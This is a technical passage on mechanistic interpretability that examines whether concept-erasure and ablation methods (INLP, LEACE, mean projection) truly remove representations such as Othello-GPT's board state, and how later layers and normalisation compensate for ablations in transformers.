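| Method | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Word prediction | Word prediction after deleting as many random directions | Word prediction with labels restored |
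|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.04% | 94.12% | – | – |
| INLP | 765 | 10.79% | 14.6% | 4.86% | 92.23% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 16.66% | 65.39% | 93.85% | 96.81% |
| LEACE | 45 | 16.28% | 70.96% | 94.01% | 96.83% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the chosen ones, so the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the tags. In the 2020 run, removing the chosen directions had done more harm. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the reversal to chance factors such as the classifiers' starting weights, which affect how many rounds INLP needs. Removing the tags lowers accuracy by 29 percentage points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, while removing random directions lowers it by less than one, which is good evidence that the tags matter. The new probes still score about 3 points above the constant guess, so neither method quite removed all trace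 of the tags on new data. The numbers come from a single run, but the gaps are large.

Removing a direction by orthogonal projection also shrinks any feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, the feature's squared length falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) explains. At ρ = 0.6, the feature keeps 80% of its length. An oblique projection can leave the feature intact, but only by amplifying other components, and the amplification grows without limit as the two directions approach each other.

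Correlations in the data cause a different problem, which no choice of projection avoids. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Anyone who knows the verb then also knows its grammatical number, so deleting all information about number means deleting the verb's identity. They conclude that zero remaining information is the wrong target when features are correlated. Instead, they pair the number component of one activation with the rest of another, which breaks the correlation, and then measure how much information about number the rest contains.

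In Othello, a player can only place a disc next to one that is already there, so a square's neighbours partly predict whether it is occupied. A new probe that scores a little above the constant guess may therefore be using the neighbours' states rather than a remnant of the deleted state. Ablating further until the probe does no better than the constant guess could damage the representation of those neighbours. The researcher can check for this damage by retraining probes for the other squares and seeing whether their accuracy has dropped.

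### The test on Othello-GPT's board

In an appendix to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (October 2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues used the new-probe check to test whether Othello-GPT holds redundant copies of the board. For each square, they trained a linear probe for mine, yours and empty on the residual stream at the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 other games. A probe with three classes has three weight vectors, but only the differences between them affect which class the probe predicts, and two differences determine the third. Singh and colleagues therefore set the activations' components along two difference directions to zero and retrained the probe on the same games. The retrained probe's accuracy was 33%, which they describe as random and take as confirmation that the representation is unique.

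This amounts to a single round of INLP, which left a new probe well above chance in the two-coordinate example but apparently left nothing for a new probe to decode here. So if someone deletes the same directions and the predicted moves don't change, a failed linear removal at that layer is an unlikely explanation.

The new probe's failure in Othello-GPT is weaker evidence that the state had only one copy. Suppose both coordinates in the example had the same noise variance. The best probe would then point along (1, 1), which is also the difference in means, and projecting it out would delete both copies of s. A new probe would fail just as it did in Othello-GPT. So the result rules out a leftover copy that a linear probe can read, but the deleted directions may have combined the outputs of several components that each wrote the square's state separately.

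A baseline of 33% is right only if the three classes are equally common or count equally in the average. Li and colleagues report an error rate of 52.95% for always guessing that a square is empty, so that guess is right about 47% of the time. (A footnote in their paper reverses these numbers, but a board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so slightly fewer than half of the squares are empty on average over a full game.) A probe with no information about a square should still learn to give the most common answer and score at least that well.

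How to interpret the shortfall depends on how Singh and colleagues calculated accuracy. If they averaged it over the three classes with equal weight, a constant guess scores exactly 33% and their result stands. If they used plain accuracy, as the appendix describes, the retrained probe did worse than a constant guess. In that case it may have trained badly, which would make it poor evidence that the information is gone. Scores below a constant guess also occur in the BERT comparison, where new probes for coarse tags scored 24.06% after mean projection and 25.87% after LEACE, while always guessing the most common tag would have scored 31.76%. Reporting accuracy for each class next to the constant guess for each square would settle the question for Othello-GPT.

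Even on the favourable reading, the test covers only linear information at one layer. Some neurons in layer 5 of Othello-GPT already respond to the patterns that make a move legal, so part of the network has used the board by the end of that layer. Deleting the board there can't undo what those neurons have already added to the activations. The appendix also reports the accuracy of the probes but not the predicted moves, so it doesn't test whether the network needs the deleted directions. A clean removal at one layer also may not last. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to delete a galaxy's spatial extent from a model's activations and could decode it again one layer later.

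## Looking for the state in later layers after its removal

Zhang and colleagues deleted a network's representation of a galaxy's extent, but the extent could be read again one layer later. A deleted board state could come back in the same way. Later layers would then still have a working board state, and an unchanged output would be little evidence of whether the network needs one. To check whether the state has come back, a researcher has to look for it in every layer after the deletion.

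A layer can't create information that nothing in its input carries. If a deleted board reappears, the deletion missed some source of it, and there are three places to look:

- the edited vector itself, which may still hold the board in a form the probe can't read
- the vectors at earlier token positions, which hold boards of their own
- the moves

World states are easy to restore because the moves determine the board completely, and all of them stay in the input. Deleting every trace of the board from a layer would require deleting the moves too, which would leave the network with nothing to predict from.

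Othello-GPT predicts the next move from the vector at the last position. Deleting the board state from that vector leaves the vectors at up to 58 earlier positions unchanged, and the attention heads in every later layer take input from them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the vectors at all positions must be taken together to capture all the information that a layer passes to later layers.

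The board one move earlier differs from the current one only by the newest disc and the discs it flipped. The network codes discs as "mine" or "yours", so a head that copied this earlier board would have to swap the labels, whereas a head that copied the board from two moves back would not. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend to every second position. Copying without a swap would need this pattern, but they did not test whether these heads copy boards.

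Whether a square is empty is even simpler. Attention heads in the first layer carry each move to later positions, and their output points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (average cosine −0.862). A probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads act and 98.9% afterwards, so one round of attention is enough to build this part of the board. Ownership takes more layers because it depends on flips. The probe for mine, yours and empty classifies 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh.

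Even with a source of information about the board, a later layer can rebuild it only if its own weights compute boards, because an ordinary transformer cannot run its first layers again. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give some evidence that the middle layers do compute the board. They trained networks like Othello-GPT on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. On move sequences that were legal in both games, a probe at layer 5 read the altered game's board with only 67.1% accuracy. Adding a vector that marks the altered game raised this to 77.4% when added at layer 2 and to 75.8% when added at layer 3. Unless the vector shifted the probe's readings directly, the layers in between were still working out the board.

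It is harder to tell whether the top layers can restore the board state after it is removed. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at layers 5, 6 and 7 of Othello-GPT, counting from 0. But information stays in the residual stream unless something removes it, so the last two layers might carry the board state forward without being able to restore it.

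### Following the state through the network

The procedure extends the new-probe check to the rest of the network:

1. Delete the state at layer k, at the last position only, and confirm with a new probe that it is gone there.
2. Train new probes on the ablated activations of every later layer. Apply the probes from the unmodified network as well.
3. Delete the state at every later layer too, and see whether the output changes.
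4. Go back to a single layer, but delete the state at every token position.
5. Delete it at the last position again, once with the later attention heads frozen and once with those heads cut off from earlier positions.

Each run needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions in the same places, since deleting anything at many layers may damage the output.

In step 2, the new probes find the state in any linear form, and the old probes show whether it has returned in its usual directions, which are presumably the ones the later layers read it from.

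Partial recovery should be compared with a guess that ignores flips, which already gets about 80% of squares right. A new probe that reaches 80% may only be detecting who played where. High accuracy can also mislead. Suppose s is 1 or −1, layer k holds s, and a later layer always adds another s. The total is 2s in the unmodified run and s after the deletion. A probe decodes s perfectly in both runs, but a neuron that needs an input above 1.5 would respond only in the unmodified run. Measuring the distance between the class means along the probe's direction, in addition to accuracy, would reveal this difference.

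If the state stays absent from every later layer and the output is still unchanged, later recovery probably does not explain the result. Either the layers before k had already used the state, or the network produces the output without it. If the state does return, step 3 tests whether the output depends on it. If step 3 breaks the output and the random control does not, the output depended on the restored state, and the original null result was a false negative. If the output is still unchanged after step 3, it did not need the restored state.

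In step 3, the researcher has to delete the state twice in each layer, once before the MLP and once after it. Within each layer, the attention heads write first and the MLP then takes their output as input. If the researcher deletes the state only at the end of each layer, the heads can restore the board state and the MLP can use it before the next deletion.

A state may also return too late to affect the output. If the network's move predictions have already settled by layer 6, a board state that reappears at layer 7 doesn't explain why the output stayed the same. Applying the unembedding to each layer's activations gives a rough idea of when the predictions settle.

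### Telling a surviving copy from a recomputation

Steps 4 and 5 help locate the source. The table shows the result to expect if a single source did all the restoring.

| Test | Leftover in the edited vector | Boards at earlier positions | Moves at earlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at the last position | returns | returns | returns |
| Same, with later heads cut off from earlier positions | returns | stays absent | stays absent |
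| Delete at every position | returns | stays absent | returns |
| Delete at the last position and plant a false board at earlier ones | true board returns | false board returns | true board returns |

Deleting the board representation at every position can help separate copying from recomputation. If the board no longer reappears in later layers, they were relying on copies. If it does reappear, they probably recomputed it from the moves, although a nonlinear remnant of the board at earlier positions would give the same results. Disabling attention heads can't separate the two explanations, because the boards and the moves are stored at the same positions.

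In the last row, the researcher edits the boards encoded at earlier positions, for example to show a white disc as black, but leaves the moves unchanged. The edited boards then conflict with the moves, and the restored board should match whichever source the later layers use. This test is more informative than a deletion because it doesn't rely on something being absent.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran a test of this kind on Huginn, a language model that passes its activations through the same four layers 16 times and feeds the prompt in again at each pass. A concept that the model works out in the first few passes stays readable in all the later ones, which looks like memory. But when Wang and Reid cut off the repeated prompt from the eighth pass, the concept was lost within one pass. (The word for it fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749, and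 then to about 40,000, which is chance.)

Their other test is cleaner because the model always has a normal prompt, whereas losing the prompt could disrupt a model in many ways. From a given pass onwards, they replaced the repeated prompt with one that differed in a single word. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came as late as pass 12, so the model was recomputing the concept throughout.

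Freezing the heads is a separate test of whether the network reacts to the deletion. If the edit changes only the last position, the earlier positions stay the same as in the unmodified run, because information in these models flows only forwards. The output of a head that reads from those positions therefore stays much the same unless its attention pattern changes. If the board state reappears in later layers with the heads frozen, their usual output was enough to restore it, perhaps with help from the MLPs. If it reappears only when the heads are free to respond, they are acting as backups.

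### Deleted properties that come back

The amnesic probing experiments on BERT applied this test layer by layer. The researchers deleted a property from every token in a sentence except BERT's special tokens at one layer, then trained new probes at every later layer. When the words were visible, the later probes could recover coarse part-of-speech tags well after an early deletion. Deleting the tags at one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points for deletions in the upper layers.

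When the word to be predicted was masked, the pattern reversed. After a deletion at the second layer, later probes were only 32.7% to 42.1% accurate, little better than the 31.76% from always guessing the most common tag. The results probably differ because a visible word mostly fixes its own part of speech, so later layers can derive the tag again from the word, while at a masked position they have only what earlier layers gathered from the context. The last position in Othello-GPT is closer to the masked case. It holds the latest move, which gives little information about most of the board, so the rest has to come from other positions.

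The damage to word prediction is consistent with this. Deleting the tags did the most harm at layer 11 when the words were visible, and around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the word was masked. But these experiments used INLP, which deletes much more than the tags, so some of what failed to return may have been lost as a side effect.

In looped models, recovery can completely hide an effect. Ouro, another model Wang and Reid studied, runs its input through 48 layers four times. Their method assigns each word a direction in the activations, and they deleted the direction for a concept that the answer depended on. When they deleted it in the last three loops, 71% of previously correct answers stayed correct, but all 42 did when they deleted it only in the second loop. A researcher who had tried only the second-loop deletion would have concluded that the concept played no part in the answer.

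Wang and Reid did find an effect when they deleted more directions. Removing the ten that best reconstructed each activation, again only in the second loop, left 6 of the 42 answers correct, while removing ten random directions left 87% to 97% correct across the models they tested. They conclude that the next loop can restore one missing direction but not the wider content. The concept may instead have survived the narrow deletion in neighbouring directions of the same layers, so nothing had to restore it. Training a new probe on the ablated activations would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, recomputation is more plausible in Ouro than in Othello-GPT, because Ouro uses the same weights in every loop, while Othello-GPT's eight layers have different weights.

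Information can also outlive a deletion by moving to other positions beforehand. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested a model that describes images, setting the activations at all the image tokens to zero from a chosen layer. In the early layers this was catastrophic. After layer 12 it had a negligible effect on the coherence of the descriptions, apparently because the text positions had already taken over what they needed. (Coherence is a forgiving measure, and a description can stay coherent while it loses details.)

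Several studies add a vector to the activations instead of deleting one, then track how it fades in later layers. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) examines language models that produce text by refining a noisy draft in steps. How far along the process is can be read from their activations. Changing this reading in early layers had no effect on the output. After a change at layer 6, the readings in later layers drifted back until they nearly matched those of the unmodified run. Only extreme settings left a lasting difference. The draft itself presumably shows how far along the process is, much as the moves in a game determine the board, so later layers could use it to correct the reading.

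*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector is added to a language model's activations, they become more similar to their normal values over the following layers. That alone is weak evidence of correction, since every layer adds to the residual stream and a fixed disturbance becomes a smaller share of a growing total. But the paper also reports that the disturbance decayed exponentially when measured along its own direction. Ordinary growth would have left that measurement unchanged, so later layers must have been adding something that partly cancelled the disturbance.

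The correction may begin in the very next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, layers tend to write partly against the layer before them. To a first approximation, the next layer turns a change Δ along certain directions into

change after the next layer = (1 + λ) · Δ

where λ is the layer's response to one unit of change. Among the directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly, many had a λ near −1, so the next layer cancelled the change, and others had a λ of about 0.5, so the change grew. Whether a deletion lasts may therefore depend on the direction. When Patrawala and colleagues took a layer's whole contribution out of the next layer's input, the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, most strongly early in the network. They caution that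 so large a change creates states that never occur in normal use. The pattern of correction was also absent from GPT-2, and Othello-GPT follows the GPT design, so it may not apply there.

An edit can also last because later layers have already acted on it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that adds a vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one. If the network has converted the edit into another representation in between, the effect should outlast the subtraction. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late, at about blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

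The same idea can narrow down where a network uses its board. If deleting the board at every layer from k onwards breaks the predictions, the researcher can try stopping the deletion at different later layers and see when the predictions recover. This works only if the board is available again once the deletion stops, which the probes can confirm.

### One edit or several in Othello-GPT

In Othello-GPT, the direct evidence for recovery comes from edits. In one game, Li and colleagues changed the disc on square C4 to black at the fifth layer, but one layer later it was back to its old colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc stayed black. Repeated edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors per case, compared with 2.59 without an edit.

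Nanda and colleagues made simpler edits, only adding a probe direction at several layers. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without either edit. Erasing worked surprisingly well, given that the move that placed the disc was still in the input and the first layer's heads had already passed it on, so editing enough layers evidently outweighs that information.

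Edits at too few layers may fail because of leftover information or self-repair, but they may also fail because the total edit is too small. Each edit adds a vector of fixed size, so five edits add about five times as much as one. Comparing five edits with a single edit of five times the size would test this. If the large edit worked equally well, the number of layers would not explain the failures. Chawla and colleagues applied their board edits at all eight layers and acknowledge that this may be excessive. They leave single-layer ablations and possible compensation as open questions.

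The disc on C4 changed back to its old colour, which seems to favour repair. But the sixth layer might write the old colour in every run, edited or not, and outweigh a small edit. Freezing that layer's output would distinguish the two explanations. If the colour still reverted, the layer was not responding to the edit. Deletions avoid the problem of edit size, because repeating a deletion removes only what the network has written since the previous one.

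Wang and Reid found that single edits in Ouro can also fail for opposite reasons at different depths. They replaced an intermediate concept with another and counted how often the answer changed to match. Editing loops 2 to 4 together succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4. When the loop 2 edit failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, where the old answer ranked first again. An edit to loop 4 can't be undone this way because no loop follows it. When that edit failed, the old answer already ranked first at the start of the loop, and the edit raised the new one only to rank 11.

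In Othello-GPT, an edit at one late layer can fail because later layers undo it or because it comes too late to affect the predicted moves, so the failure alone is not evidence of repair. Tracking the represented board and the predicted moves layer by layer would distinguish the two cases. If later layers undo the edit, the board changes and then reverts. If the edit comes too late, the board stays changed but the predicted moves don't change to match it.

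Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider whether a representation that needs several edits still counts as a world model, because their definition seems to rule it out. The definition requires the network's computation to pass through the representation, which for a transformer means the vectors at all positions of one layer. Edits to the last position at several layers don't fit this definition. Li et al. therefore treat each layer as a separate cut with its own world model, and the repeated edits as a combination of edits to all of these models. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write the board and several others use it, so one layer may be enough to read the board but not to control it.

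This seems reasonable, but it means a single-layer result can establish less. If the board at layer 4 is only one of several versions, deleting it tests only that version. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also imagine a new technique that would edit all positions at a single layer and have a strong effect. Deleting the board at all positions, as in step 4, is the natural counterpart, though the moves would still reach later layers.

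### Recovery from damaged inputs

Networks also recover from damage to their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then deleted or replaced some of the numbers. The networks often still predicted the right next number although they had never seen a damaged sequence in training, so recovery doesn't require training for that purpose.

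To find out where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck restored normal activations at individual positions and measured the change in the correct answer's logit. In the first layer of a ten-layer network, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring damaged positions had little effect, and most of the effect came from restoring intact ones. In the late layers, nearly all of it came from restoring the final position, where the network makes its prediction. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

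A researcher who deletes a state should choose the positions to suit the layer. Deleting it where the information entered may have no effect in a later layer, once the network has moved the information elsewhere. Deleting it at the final position in an early layer may also have no effect, because the information hasn't arrived there yet.

Garg and Beck also disabled up to all eight heads in a single layer, and average accuracy hardly fell. They infer that recovery does not depend on any one layer's heads. However, an average over layers could hide one layer that matters, and other heads may have compensated for the disabled ones.

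Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it, and the difference matters for world states. A few intact numbers are enough to reveal the rule of an arithmetic sequence, but an Othello game has much less redundancy, since a single missing move can change the owner of many discs. However, deleting the network's internal representation of the board leaves every move in the input intact, so later layers have more information than those in Garg and Beck's networks, which received damaged inputs.

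These results also suggest that overall similarity to the unmodified run is a poor substitute for probing the state itself. In the small networks, the cosine similarity between damaged and normal activations predicted fairly well which sequences the network would get right. In the language models, however, probes trained on the full activations often predicted success much better than cosine similarity did.

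### When the output bypasses the board

Sometimes Othello-GPT may not need to rebuild the board state after its removal, since late in the game it often finds the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board.

Part of this effect could come from how Nanda and colleagues measured it, since they required a probe to get all 64 squares right. If a probe is right on 99% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of the time. They therefore tried looser standards, such as getting 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make each legal move legal, but the moves still often came first.

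The standard for moves, however, gets easier to meet as the board fills up. The moves counted as right if the N highest-ranked squares were exactly the N legal ones. With three empty squares left, two of them legal, a random ranking of the empty squares succeeds one time in three. The network can tell which squares are empty from the first layer on, so a crude rule could do well late in the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that such a rule might combine emptiness with features such as being surrounded by one's own discs or lying on the border.

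The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game, and it is unclear why. The network may not compute a perfect board because a simpler rule is enough, or it may have learned the simpler rule because it has difficulty computing the board.

But their edits still worked after move 30, so the board matters there too. The edits change a disc's colour and therefore which moves are legal, and a rule based only on empty squares would not respond to that change. Nanda and colleagues hypothesize that early layers make a rough guess with simple rules and later layers refine it using the board, which would fit both findings.

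But deleting the board may not change the output, even if editing it does. An edit gives the later layers a false board, and the predictions change if those layers use it. A deletion leaves them with no board, so the rough guess may remain unchanged. If that guess was already right, the output would stay the same even though the network normally uses the board. Probes would find no board in the later layers, just as they would if the network had never used it.

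A researcher could separate these cases by deleting only the difference between "mine" and "yours" at every later layer, leaving the information about empty squares intact, and scoring early and late positions separately. If the network falls back on a simple rule late in the game, the deletion should do much more harm before move 30 than after it.

Averages over late positions could hide an effect. Chawla and colleagues took one of their networks trained on two games and disabled a small circuit that distinguishes the games. The total probability on valid moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves valid only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. In Othello, the corresponding cases are late positions with an empty square where the player can't legally move, because the crude rule gives the wrong answer there. If the network still avoids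 such squares after the deletion, and the probes can't recover ownership from any later layer, the network probably doesn't use the board to rule them out from layer k onwards.

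## Measuring how far later components compensate

Probes can show that a deleted state reappears in later layers, but not how much of the ablation's effect on the output this hides. Researchers have measured this for attention heads in language models by comparing how much the output changed with how much it would have changed if no other component had responded.

Rushing and Nanda define the difference as

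self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

Here the logit is that of the correct next token, and each change is the value in the ablated run minus the value in the unmodified run. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to this logit and an ablation reduces that contribution to zero. The direct effect then changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network restored 60% of the loss.

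If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because the ablation has also harmed later components. If the logit had risen by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the 0.5 the head contributed. The measure subtracts breakage from repair, so a head whose ablation causes 0.3 of each scores zero.

The logit is a sum of direct effects once the final normalisation factor is fixed, which makes it possible to split the repair:

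self-repair = change in later heads' direct effects + change in later MLP layers' direct effects + effect of the final normalisation

The researcher gets the first two terms by computing each later component's direct effect in both runs, using the normalisation factor from the unmodified run for both. The remaining compensation comes from the normalisation. If the direct effects of later heads rose by 0.12 in the example and those of later MLP layers by 0.08, the normalisation accounts for the remaining 0.10.

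### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that names Honus Wagner and stops before giving his sport, baseball. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at each prompt's final position, replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

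In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute more to the logit, while other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers had been pushing the logit down and did so less after the ablation, which also raised the logit.

McGrath and colleagues measured this over the whole dataset by adding up the changes in direct effect of all later attention and MLP layers and comparing the sum with the ablated layer's direct effect. They kept the normalisation factor fixed, so their sum leaves out the third term of the split above. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. A direct loss of 1 would therefore lower the logit by about 0.3.

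They also found that, for attention at layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. This measures how consistently compensation scales with the direct effect, not how much of the loss was restored. If later layers always restored exactly 10% of the loss, the variance explained would be 100%.

Beyond layer 13, compensation grew by less than one unit for each unit of direct effect, so the ablations still did some damage. In early layers, compensation was only weakly related to direct effect because these layers have almost no direct effect, even though ablating them changes the output a lot.

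The source of the compensation also changed with depth. Later attention layers contributed more of it after ablations in early layers. But at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers reducing the logit less than they had before the ablation, and little came from other heads taking over.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample, and a whole layer is a lot to remove at once. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on text from the Pile, a large and varied training corpus. They used a million tokens for most models and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Since a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they computed most of their averages over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

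Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family and size tested, though on average the repair was partial. It also appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head.

The amount of self-repair varies widely around the average. For the same head, the network might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but the size of these effects hardly predicted how the logit would change after ablation. McGrath and colleagues had found similar noise when ablating whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results. When the average change is near zero, it is therefore worth checking individual inputs, since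 falls and rises may be cancelling out.

Rushing and Nanda traced the MLP part of the repair to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and picked the tokens on which that layer restored the most. The neuron that restored the most on a given token usually lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, on more than 40% of the selected tokens the top neuron restored 10% of one head's direct effect.

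However, the largest of 11,008 changes will look large even if most of them are noise. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly, some up and some down, and that these changes mostly cancel, so the changes in the top few neurons can add up to more than the layer's total repair. The top neurons also differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that restored the most on more than 16% of the tokens. This makes freezing harder, because there may be no short list of neurons that covers every input.

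### How normalisation hides a loss

Before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream x by a factor S proportional to its length. (The usual form, LayerNorm, also subtracts a mean, which one can absorb into the weights.) If u is the unembedding direction for the correct token, then

logit = (x · u) / S

Suppose an ablation in the last layer adds Δ to the stream and changes the factor to S′. Researchers compute direct effects with the original factor, so the change in direct effect is ΔDE = (Δ · u) / S. The new logit is

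(x · u + Δ · u) / S′ = (S/S′) · (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit gives

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the logit is 15, the direct loss is 0.3 and the factor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 · 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 · (−0.3) = −0.306. The logit therefore falls by only 0.006 instead of 0.3, although no head or neuron responded to the ablation.

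The factor shrinks because the ablation makes the residual stream shorter. If h is the head's output, removing it changes the squared length from ‖x‖² to

‖x − h‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x · h + ‖h‖²

This is smaller whenever x · h is more than half of ‖h‖². Rushing and Nanda suggest this is common because components often write in similar directions, especially on tokens where the head strongly favours the correct answer and other components probably do too. The two researchers selected those tokens, so their averages may overstate the effect for typical text.

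The kind of ablation matters because each puts something different in the head's place. Let x have length 10 and h length 1, with x · h = 3, and assume that any replacement is perpendicular to the rest of the stream:

| Ablation | Replacement | Squared length afterwards | S/S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | 95 | 1.026 |
| Mean | average output, here of length 0.5 | 95.25 | 1.025 |
| Resample | output on another input, of length 1 | 96 | 1.021 |

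The average output is shorter here because outputs on different inputs partly cancel. Measurements on one head in Pythia-160M follow the same order. On the selected tokens, the factor shrank in every case under zero ablation, in 98.75% under mean ablation and in 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head in the same model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. On one head of GPT-2 Small, however, all three methods had similar effects. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

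McGrath and colleagues found that the results of resample ablation varied substantially with the prompt that supplied the replacement activations, so one needs to run the network with many such prompts and average the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the activations and runs the network once.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, not of the repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the network restores 0.6, with 0.3 of that coming from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for half of the repair. They also limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100%, because dividing by small direct effects gives extreme values. This limit can make noise average to a positive share. For example, two tokens with shares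 of +60% and −60% average to zero, but after the limit they average to 30%.

Independent evidence indicates that the rescaling is large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the direct effect for every head in GPT-2 Small. One held the normalisation factor fixed, and the other subtracted the head's output from the final stream and let the factor change. They differed by 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). These are absolute differences, so they don't show how often the rescaling hid a loss rather than adding to it. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with a constant factor, with a small loss of accuracy, and in those models the two versions agreed exactly. Repeating an ablation on such a model would rule out repair by normalisation, though fine-tuning may have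 changed the model in other ways too.

The rescaling applies the same factor to all logits, so how much of the loss it hides also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the second-ranked token's is 13, and the ablated head contributed nothing to the second. After the ablation above, the logits are 14.994 and 13.26. The difference between them falls from 2 to 1.734, which reveals 0.266 of the 0.3 loss, while the correct logit alone falls by only 0.006.

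This may be why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured differences between logits, found so little normalisation repair, at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they checked. Another possible reason is that they swapped activations for those from an opposite input instead of deleting them, and a swap can lengthen the residual stream. They still recommend freezing the normalisation when deleting anything.

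The usual score for Othello-GPT depends only on which moves rank highest. The final normalisation rescales all logits by the same positive number (apart from any constant bias), which doesn't change their order, so it can't explain an unchanged score by itself. Normalisation inside the network could, because each later layer also rescales its input, which amplifies whatever the ablation left behind.

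### Repair in small and large models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, applied the same accounting to six Pythia models. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. They ablated heads that fetch the right name from the sentence, chosen so that the direct loss was about 0.8 in each model. They counted the other heads separately from suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the network is about to predict.

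| Model | Direct loss | Suppression heads | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
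| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

Positive numbers in the middle four columns offset the loss, and a negative number in the last column means the score rose. The three smaller models restored slightly more than they had lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. Othello-GPT is far smaller than any of these models, but the pattern comes from one language task and may not extend to Othello-GPT.

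Other heads can compensate substantially even when their net response is small. In the largest model, they restored a net 0.071, but when Gupta and colleagues froze the 34 heads that supplied 90% of the positive responses, the score fell by 0.878 instead of 0.581. They suggest that changes in opposite directions may have partly cancelled in the sum. Adding up changes in direct effect can therefore miss compensation that freezing the suspected components would reveal.

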